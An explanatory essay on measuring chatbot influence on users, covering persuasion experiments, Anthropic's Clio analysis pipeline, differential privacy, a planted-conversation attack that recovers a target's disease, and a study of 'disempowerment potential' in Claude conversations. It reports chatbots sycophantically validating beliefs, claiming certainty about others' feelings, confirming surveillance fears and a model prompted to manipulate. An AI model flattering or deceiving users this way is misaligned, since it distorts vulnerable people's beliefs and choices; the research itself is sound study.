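# What deployment logs and platform data show about AI influence on users

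## What is being measured, and what deployment data add to laboratory studies

Hundreds of millions of people talk every week with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These conversations can change what people believe, feel and do, sometimes in ways they would object to if they understood how the change came about. Researchers study this influence in the laboratory and in deployment, the ordinary use of a released product. In laboratory studies, now usually run online with paid volunteers, researchers decide who talks to which system about what, then measure beliefs or actions. In deployment, the developer (the company that builds or runs the system) records what users wrote, how long they stayed and how they reacted when the product changed. Deployment data cover far more people than any experiment could recruit, and cover them in their everyday use, but are much harder to draw conclusions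 from.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour that someone or something else brings about. Open persuasion is influence through reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. Usage varies a little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts manipulation as a kind of persuasion and calls the benign kind "rational persuasion", while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping. Both use roughly the same test for manipulation, which is whether the influence leaves the person able to deliberate.

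The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists familiar manipulative tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on yours. Counting these tactics in stored conversations is an unreliable way to measure manipulation, because the meaning and effect of a message depend on the user's situation. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her friends do not appreciate her and that she should skip Saturday's dinner. This may be fair comment if she has just described a year of slights, but otherwise it looks more like an attempt to isolate her. A confident person may shrug off a remark that a depressed one acts on, and if the user had already decided to stay at home, the message did not change what she did. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes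 manipulation as getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do, but a transcript seldom contains a reliable record of that initial inclination.

Asking users whether they were manipulated does not settle the question either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that manipulation is often covert, so the people affected may not know about it, and that being asked can predispose them to say yes.

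There is some direct evidence that counting sentences that look manipulative in a set of conversations is a poor way to estimate how many people were manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the experiments on public policy, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of moving the participant for or against a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A second language model then checked every response for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change, though this analysis was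 exploratory and the result should be treated with caution.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) handle the problem by mostly rating a more modest target, "disempowerment potential". The term means features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not they did.

### What a laboratory experiment can establish

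*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific rated their agreement with one of ten British policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Each was then randomly assigned to chat with an AI model told to persuade them, a human persuader, or an AI model that discussed a neutral subject. The persuasive chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the volunteers then rated the statement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses, moved agreement 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. The persuasive AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, or about 13 points further than the neutral chat. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus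 to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6.

Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance before the conversation starts, so nobody ends up with the AI because they were already wavering. It also lets researchers test what causes an effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence that the lead comes from the volume of text and claims. Such evidence would be very hard to get from records of ordinary use, where long and short answers go to different people asking different things.

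The 13 points measure influence, though, and an unknown part of that influence may not be open persuasion by reasons. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The setting also differs from ordinary chatbot use. The participants did not choose the topics, and a policy statement has little in common with the subjects a user might discuss with a chatbot at length, such as a failing marriage. The stakes were £1. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, whereas much of the influence that worries people would be an unprompted by-product of a user asking for help. Participants were paid around £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues say a sustained 14-minute exchange would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also recontacted participants five to ten months later, and in that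 group the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They leave open whether repeated conversations, which daily chatbot users have, would sustain or increase the effect.

The biggest gap in the experiments is their coverage of rare users. If a harmful pattern occurred in one conversation in a thousand, all four experiments together would contain about 19 examples, assuming the volunteers were as susceptible as everyone else. The volunteers were adults, fluent in English, who had signed up for research, and the team excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. Teenagers and people in the middle of a psychotic episode are either barred from such studies or unlikely to enrol. More money would not fix this, because Akbulut and colleagues note that inducing real harm in an experiment is ethically indefensible, so experiments are designed to exclude the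 worst outcomes.

### The counterfactual and selection

Random assignment solves a problem that remains in most deployment data. In the policy experiment, the effect of the persuasion on one participant is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her agreement after the persuasive conversation and Y(0) is her agreement after the neutral one. She has only one of these conversations, so researchers observe only one of the two values. The other is the counterfactual, what the same person would have believed, felt or done without the exposure or with a different version of it, and collecting more data about her cannot reveal it.

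An experiment avoids this problem for averages. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the neutral group's mean rating is an unbiased estimate of the mean Y(0) that the persuaded group would have had, and subtracting it from the persuaded group's mean gives the average effect. Individual effects remain unknown. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 and the rest did not move. This may not matter much for persuasion on policy, but it does for manipulation, where the concern is largely about a vulnerable minority.

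Researchers also have to choose what stands in for Y(0). The AI's effect is about 13 points compared with the neutral chat, but 4.6 points compared with an elite debater arguing the same side. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin makes this the central question about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and says people should always ask "Compared to what?" A user whose chatbot praises a reckless plan might otherwise have heard the same praise from a friend, or might have asked nobody and dropped the idea. Comparing the user with her earlier self doesn't solve this problem because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of those changes are good.

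Outside experiments, groups form by selection, which takes two forms. In the first, the groups already differed before the influence under study. If lonely people turn to chatbots more, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if the chatbots do nothing to them, and comparing the two groups mixes the effect of use with the reasons for it. In the second, the sample leaves out part of the population. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of ChatGPT's voice mode through a pop-up on the website, when the voice mode had only recently spread beyond phones, so the sample included only people who used the website and chose to answer. Laboratory studies avoid the first problem by assigning people to groups, but the second is a serious problem for them.

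### Logs, telemetry and A/B tests

Conversation logs are the stored text of exchanges between users and an AI system. They are naturally suited to measuring a pattern's prevalence, which is the share of conversations or users in which it occurs. These two shares can differ greatly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, ten are emotionally dependent on a chatbot and have 100 conversations each with it a month, all showing the dependence. The other 990 have ten conversations each a month, none showing it. Prevalence is then 1% of users but about 9% of conversations, and either figure would be accurate in a headline.

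Developers mostly use LLM classifiers to label conversations, because there are millions of them, too many for people to read, and users would not want people to read them. An LLM classifier is a language model prompted with a description of a pattern and asked whether a given conversation shows it. For example, one of the 25 classifiers that Phang and colleagues built checks whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and outputs yes, no or unsure. Pet names are easy to identify, but emotional dependence takes more interpretation. Classifier errors do the most damage when the pattern is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases. Classifiers also use only the text of the conversation, so they can detect that a user thanked the chatbot for opening her eyes, but not what she believed the week before.

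Usage telemetry is the record of user behaviour other than the text of conversations, such as session length, return visits and ratings. It can show who is affected and when if the developer links it to accounts. Phang and colleagues, for instance, followed the usage of around 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode over three months. An analyst with such data could see that a small group's use doubled within weeks, or that it is concentrated after midnight, but would have to guess why. Rising use might mean that the chatbot is fostering dependence, that the user has lost a job and has more free time, or that the product has become more useful.

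An A/B test addresses this ambiguity. The company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares a measured outcome, as in a laboratory experiment, but the users have their own purposes and usually do not know they are being tested. The test can establish how changing the system changes that outcome. For judging manipulation, this is probably the most valuable of the three kinds of evidence, but it has two limitations. First, the company chooses the outcome, often an engagement metric such as messages sent or daily return, and a version can do well on that metric while leaving its users worse off. Second, Y(1) and Y(0) are outcomes under the new and old versions, so the test does not show what would happen without the chatbot. That comparison may be becoming impossible to make. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* notes that it would now be difficult to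 find a comparison group that has not used chatbots, and Gilbert, a researcher the magazine interviewed, thinks it would be unethical to create one by denying people access for years.

The three kinds of data reveal more when combined. For example, a developer could run a classifier for guilt-tripping on conversations from both arms of an A/B test, then use telemetry to see whether the difference is mainly among the heaviest users. This would come closer to measuring manipulation in real use than anything a university can do alone, although it would still miss what happens to people after they close the app.

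### Four limits on deployment evidence

Deployment data have four limits. First, logs and telemetry record what users did with the system they had, but not what the same users would have done without it. Second, the passages that would reveal a user's vulnerability are also the most private, so researchers tend to use labels, summaries and single conversations separated from the rest of the person's history. Third, a company that runs many analyses can publish only the reassuring ones. Fourth, researchers depend on developers, who hold the data and control the experiments, and who, as Carroll and colleagues remarked of recommender systems in 2023, rarely permit research whose conclusions might hurt their reputation.

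## Clio: analysing private conversations without people reading them

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built Clio to find patterns in users' conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Much of what Anthropic publishes about its users relies on Clio, including the disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues, so whatever Clio discards is also missing from those findings.

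### From conversation to cluster

Suppose a woman in Leeds tells Claude that her sister Joanne has left her off a wedding guest list. Claude suggests that she might be happier without Joanne in her life, and she asks it to write a message ending contact.

Clio first draws a random sample of conversations. A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) then answers set questions about each one. Tamkin and colleagues call these answers "facets". The main question is what the user's overall request was. The model has to answer in at most two sentences, without names, locations or other proper nouns. For the woman in Leeds, the answer might be that the user asked for help writing a message to end contact with a family member.

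Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The request about Joanne would probably be grouped with other difficult messages to relatives.

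Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model receives 50 answers from inside it and 50 from just outside it for contrast, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. This model is also told to leave out private details. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Clio also arranges the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

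By the end, Joanne's name and the city are gone, as intended. The fact that Claude raised the idea of cutting contact is also gone, because the question was only about the user's request. An analyst could add a question about who first proposed the decision, but would have to think of it before the run.

### What the validation covered

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It placed 84% correctly in a similar set about harmful subjects. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. To test privacy, the team used a prompted Claude model to audit 5,000 conversations. The model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. It flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations,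 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

These figures date from 2024, and the accuracy tests mostly measured how well Clio sorts topics. The artificial topics averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so the test provides little evidence of Clio's accuracy on a pattern found in only 15. A study of manipulation consists largely of questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the accuracy figures do not cover such questions, which the 2024 paper did not validate.

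The appendix also describes a bias towards alarming labels. The prompts slightly favour cluster names that describe harm, and Claude may call simple agreement "uncritical sycophancy". When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with a fixed set of answers to measure how often something happens, and cluster descriptions to get a sense of what it looks like.

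Anthropic has changed the method since 2024. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, published in 2025, used a fixed list of work tasks instead of the clusters Clio generates. The original Clio did not support analysis by geography, but by January 2026 Anthropic (2026) was publishing breakdowns by country and region. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes continuous daily sampling and a survey linked to usage data. The company has also renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it in a 2026 pilot.

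### Why rare patterns disappear

A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about 15 times in a sample of 1.5 million. If Clio dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, analysts would never see those 15 as a group. The 50 is illustrative, because neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 appendix gives the real minimums. Tamkin and colleagues also withhold the number of clusters, because it would help someone running many accounts work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

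Clio might not group the 15 conversations together before the minimum-size check anyway. It usually clusters by topic, and conversations in which a chatbot turns users against their friends could be about a wedding, a job or a football team. Clio would spread them across much larger clusters, whose descriptions mostly reflect other conversations. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, which can hide a pattern in the same way.

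An analyst could get around this by using a classifier to check every conversation in a larger sample for the pattern. Ten million conversations would contain about 100 cases and cost roughly $4,900 to check at the 2024 rate, very little for a large AI company. False positives are a harder problem, because a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 of them alongside the 100 real cases. An analyst who isn't allowed to read the conversations would struggle to tell them apart.

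Anthropic can examine rare cases for safety enforcement. Tamkin and colleagues report that it then switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic used this access to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam. The minimums therefore restrict what researchers and the public can learn much more than what Anthropic can learn.

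### The case for privacy

These restrictions are justified because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts, and describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to be discussed. Removing names doesn't make such an account anonymous, since someone who knows the person could still recognise them from the other details. The harm of being identified also depends on the subject. Anthropic notes in its appendix that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters far more if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming.

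The argument is, if anything, stronger for research on manipulation, because a file showing which users are lonely, suggestible and attached to a chatbot is what someone would need to manipulate them. The file could leak, a government could demand it, or the company's future managers could use it for marketing. Users who suspected that strangers were reading their conversations might stop confiding, which would cut some of them off from help and make the logs less informative. Without protection of this kind, a responsible company might publish nothing.

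Companies also have reasons besides privacy to withhold usage data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the data can reveal a company's user base to its competitors, and that developers face commercial pressure not to release it.

### Single transcripts or linked labels

Privacy may not require researchers to treat each conversation in isolation. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They could see that a user had let Claude settle a question about a friendship, but not whether she did this once or every night for a year.

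In OpenAI and MIT's study of emotional use of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues linked conversations to internal user identifiers, but stored only their classifiers' category labels for the study, not the text. This let them follow users over time without anyone having to read the conversations.

Classifier labels could show that signs of dependence rose from one in ten of a user's conversations to eight in ten, but not what the chatbot said to her during that time. They also cover only patterns that someone has already written a classifier for. Clio's descriptions can reveal patterns nobody expected, but they don't show how a pattern developed in one person's life.

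OpenAI's design suggests that the single-transcript limit is a judgment about acceptable risk, not a technical necessity. Anthropic has reasons for the limit, since a linked history reveals more than any one label, and *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises users that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. But Anthropic already tells people who take part in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of their usage. It could ask volunteers for permission to follow their conversations over several months, though the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. It could also link conversations inside a secure system, publish only totals, and then delete the links.

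### Differential privacy

Clio's protections are instructions and filters that Anthropic has tested, and they come with no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say such a guarantee is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. The standard one is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D be a set of user records, and D′ the same set without one person's records. A procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible outputs,

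Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without her. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times.

To protect a simple count, the publisher adds random noise to it before release. Suppose 15 users show some pattern, and each user counts once, so removing one person changes the total by at most one. Noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, gives the guarantee if its scale is 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and +3 about 95% of the time, so the published number would usually be between 12 and 18. Even someone who knew about the other 14 users could not be sure whether the woman in Leeds was the fifteenth. At ε = 0.1, the range widens to about 30 either side, which is too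 wide for a count of 15 to be useful.

So a formal guarantee does not by itself require hiding every group smaller than 50. It can still hinder research on manipulation in two ways. First, if the researchers count conversations instead of users, and one person may contribute up to 100 conversations, the noise has to be 100 times larger. Second, asking more questions weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, running 25 classifiers on the same users at ε = 1 each gives a total of ε = 25, which provides almost no protection. Keeping the total at 1 leaves ε = 0.04 for each classifier, which adds noise of up to about 75 either way and would again make a count of 15 useless.

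### Urania, and an attack on Clio

*Urania* (2025) adds differential privacy to this kind of pipeline. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several systems with formal guarantees, describes it as a differentially private version of Clio. In *Urania*, a language model extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation, and a private clustering algorithm groups the conversations. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts in each cluster, selects the top keywords, and generates the cluster's description from them.

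Google has used the method on real requests to its image generator, Nano Banana. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Urania leaked very little in a test of whether particular conversations could be identified as part of the data, and evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones.

This is encouraging for common uses, but a keyword that only a few people's conversations produce is unlikely to survive the noise. Counting a known pattern can require fairly little loss of privacy, but discovering a rare, unknown one requires more. This limit follows from the privacy guarantee itself. The loss of information about how attributes occur together looks more avoidable. *SHIP* notes that earlier work mostly handles each attribute separately. Learning that 2% of conversations involve a distressed user and 3% involve flattery does not reveal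 whether the chatbot flatters distressed users, which a researcher studying manipulation would want to know.

How well Clio's informal protections work is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using artificial medical conversations mixed with public ones. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations to make the system reveal the target's disease. When Claude models ran the pipeline on about 1,000 conversations, the attacker named the disease correctly for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 17% of targets and was right every time. Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations and 2% among 100,000.

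Anthropic says this kind of attack is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic, and staff review the results before release. The company also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from its 2026 pilot, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. Their attack shows that the protections can fail, but it weakened quickly as the sample grew, so the practical risk to a typical Claude user is probably small.

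In the audit, the specialists linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This exposed no user, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will hide more of the rare patterns from researchers.

### Deleted text and unchecked summaries

Short retention periods protect users because nobody can leak deleted text or force a company to hand it over. Tamkin and colleagues mention Anthropic's retention policies but don't state the periods. If a company kept conversations for 30 days, researchers could not examine the beginning of a dependence that took six months to form, or apply a new classifier to conversations from two years earlier. Keeping labels after deleting the text would preserve the timeline, but researchers could no longer correct wrong labels.

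Outsiders have trouble checking the results even while the text exists. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations but received only aggregate results. The teams had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one set of answers from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased. It acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. Rerunning the analysis doesn't show whether a result is right, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

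Part of this problem comes from how Anthropic has arranged access. Its staff read 200 conversations to validate Clio in 2024. An independent auditor could do the same for a sample of the conversations behind an important finding, working in a secure environment and reporting only how often the labels were right. This would still expose some very private conversations to another reader, so Anthropic should probably ask those users first.

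## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published what they call the first large-scale study of how conversations with an AI assistant might undermine people's control over their own beliefs, values and actions. They used Clio to analyze about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has the same main findings.

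### Three kinds of potential

The study treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because a transcript seldom shows someone's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly rated disempowerment potential instead. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could disempower a patient, even if he never does, because he controls her treatment and much of what she understands about her illness.

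Reality distortion potential means that Claude could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or stating with certainty what the user's ex-boyfriend is thinking. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or who is a good person. Action distortion potential means that the user lets Claude make decisions that depend on the user's values, for example by having it write personal messages and sending them unchanged. A language model rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

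| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
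| Action distortion potential | The user asks for input on a minor decision | The user repeatedly asks what to do about something important | The user hands over many decisions across her life |

The ratings depend on both stakes and repetition. One overconfident answer about a medical condition can count as moderate, while the same confidence about a film would probably not count. Role-play does not count as reality distortion, and Claude's agreement with a value judgment the user has already made does not count as value judgment distortion. Some boundaries are odd. A student submitting an ethics paper that Claude wrote counts as mild action distortion potential, but submitting a science paper would not count, because its topic is not value-laden.

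The model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. Authority projection means placing Claude above oneself, as a mentor, master or god. Attachment means forming an emotional bond with Claude, for example by treating it as a romantic partner. Reliance and dependency means needing Claude to get through the day. Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and other circumstances that make a user easier to influence.

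### What the ratings found

The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62% used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as routine debugging, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233, or 7.35% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.

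Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe value judgment distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, compared with 1 in 1,200 for severe attachment and 1 in 2,500 for severe dependency.

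The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was around 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Because software accounted for about 40% of conversations, the overall rates are a poor estimate of the rates for people who come to Claude with personal problems.

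Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. They doubt the assumption behind this estimate, that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential in the sample could have come from 1,140 users or from a much smaller group who returned every day.

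### How many of the flags are right

Suppose a million conversations contain 500 real cases of some pattern. A classifier with 90% sensitivity detects 90% of real cases, so it finds 450. If it also has 99.9% specificity, it clears 99.9% of the other 999,500 conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000. Fewer than a third of its roughly 1,450 flags are right. Researchers who counted the flags would report a prevalence of 0.145%, almost three times the true 0.05%.

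Opus rated 1,140 conversations as severe cases of reality distortion potential, about 1% of those that passed the first screening. If it wrongly rated one in a hundred of the conversations that passed as severe, those errors alone could account for the entire count. For nine in ten of its severe ratings to be right, it could make this mistake in only about one in a thousand.

The validation in Appendix B of the paper cannot establish that kind of accuracy. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. That is respectable for such subjective categories, but even a perfect score on 50 conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier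 had rated severe, which is a sensible way to test rare cases but leaves fewer of the ordinary conversations that produce most false alarms.

Agreement within one level is a lenient standard, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. Opus rated about 6,100 conversations moderate for reality distortion potential. If it had also rated 600 other moderate cases as severe, more than half of its severe ratings would be wrong. Those conversations would still be worrying, so the combined figure for moderate and severe cases, about 0.5%, is probably more reliable than the severe figure alone.

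The classifier for authority projection was meant to find users who placed Claude above themselves, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common type in the 539 conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for authority projection. Severe authority projection was also about twice as common as moderate, while every other scale had more moderate cases than severe ones, possibly because words such as "master" were enough to trigger the highest rating.

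Some errors lower the count instead. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first screening discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for this would raise the reported rates slightly, unless many of those ratings would have been false positives.

The difference between personal and technical subjects is too large to be mostly noise, but classifier error may exaggerate it. Opus could easily mistake sound relationship advice for moral dependence, but it has little chance to make that mistake in a conversation about a database. Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, as suggested earlier, would help settle this. They could start with the rated conversations that users have chosen to share.

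### What users asked for

Conversation logs can show what people ask of a chatbot when nobody has given them a task, which the persuasion experiments described earlier could not. In the Claude logs, users often asked for responses that might distort their judgment.

Sharma and colleagues grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters, then had Opus code the cluster descriptions. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already believed. False precision was the second most common, such as giving a percentage chance that someone would get back in touch. Outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In one cluster, users cited glances, emoji and the timing of text messages as evidence that someone loved them, and Claude told them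 they were right.

In most of these clusters, a user would raise a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would treat the confirmation as evidence for a larger claim. In one severe cluster, users came to see technical glitches and chance encounters as organised surveillance, while Claude used phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and rarely suggested another explanation.

Value judgments followed a steadier pattern, in which users asked "am I wrong?" or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative, Claude gave a verdict, and they came back with the next incident. For actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script. Some users asked it what to say before nearly every message to a love interest, and it gave them the wording, the emoji and the number of hours to wait before sending. Users occasionally pushed back on these instructions, but they rarely disputed Claude's moral verdicts.

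The method probably explains part of the difference between agreement and invention. Agreement is visible in a transcript, but an invented fact looks like any other fact until someone checks it, and Opus was instructed to use its judgment without researching every claim exhaustively. Claude's summaries also lean towards alarming labels, as noted earlier. So invention may be more common than these results suggest, and sycophancy somewhat less common. Still, only a very large error would make invention the more common of the two. Sycophancy is plausibly more common because users usually supply the claims they want confirmed, such as a story about colleagues plotting against them.

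### Whether this is manipulation

Anthropic concludes from these patterns that users are "not being passively manipulated". It says people voluntarily give up their own judgment, and Claude goes along with it when it should redirect them. This fairly describes much of what the study found, but users can still be manipulated by responses they asked for.

Claude sometimes tells a user that it is 100% certain about the feelings of a man it knows only from her description. This fits the earlier definition of manipulation because it deceives her about how much Claude knows, even if she asked for certainty. Similarly, a fortune-teller who tells a woman that her husband will certainly return by spring deceives her by exploiting her desperation, even though she chose to visit, asked the question, and would be disappointed by an honest answer.

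The more confident forms of validation are reasonably close to manipulation, especially when the user is in a crisis. One could object that manipulation requires intent, which a fortune-teller has, and nothing in the study indicates that Claude was trying to change anyone's mind for a purpose of its own. But the effect on the user does not depend on intent, and training that rewards agreement can produce manipulative behaviour without anyone having planned it.

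Scripts are a weaker case. A man who asks Claude to write an apology to his brother, reads it, and sends it has delegated a task. He could use his own judgment throughout, and people have long asked friends for the same help. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not always harmful and that users may simply have a lasting desire to defer. A script comes closer to manipulation if Claude first persuaded him that he can't handle his family without its help.

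The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect habits that developed across conversations. Suppose a user once asked Claude for help with her own thinking, got firm verdicts instead, and learned over several months to ask for verdicts. The latest transcript would show only her request for a verdict. The finding that users seek out these responses is solid as a description of single conversations, but it doesn't establish whether the user or Claude started the habit. The finding is also convenient for Anthropic, which built Claude.

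### Potential and harm

Critics can reasonably object that a conversation with disempowerment potential may do no harm and can look exactly like good advice. An example in the paper's appendix, from a side experiment with invented conversations, supports this objection. A user with a report due at five has eaten nothing by one o'clock, cannot think straight, and asks the assistant to decide for him. One reply tells him to stop, eat whatever is within reach, and then work for 45 minutes. The paper presents this reply as supporting disempowerment. The preferred alternative first declines to just tell him what to do, then gives much the same advice. Many people in his position would want the first reply, and it is hard to see how it would hurt them.

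More serious examples are harder to judge. One moderate cluster contains users whose spouses Claude described as abusive, often with complete certainty, after hearing only one side. Some of those spouses presumably were abusive. A woman who has been told for years that she imagines things may need someone to say plainly that her husband's behaviour is wrong. Opus has only her account, so it cannot tell her apart from a user who distorts an ordinary bad marriage. But Claude also had only one side when it answered, which is a good reason to avoid claiming certainty in either case.

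Some flagged conversations have little to do with the user's autonomy. Another moderate cluster is about 50 requests for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, with instructions to evade AI detectors. These articles may mislead their readers, but the users who requested them seem to have gotten what they wanted.

Heavy delegation can also make people feel more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the conclusion in their title from ethnographic data on 51 people who use chatbots every day. Their finding is a useful corrective to Anthropic's study, which was designed to look for losses. But perceived gains aren't conclusive evidence, since a user who has just adopted a false belief may also feel that she finally understands her situation.

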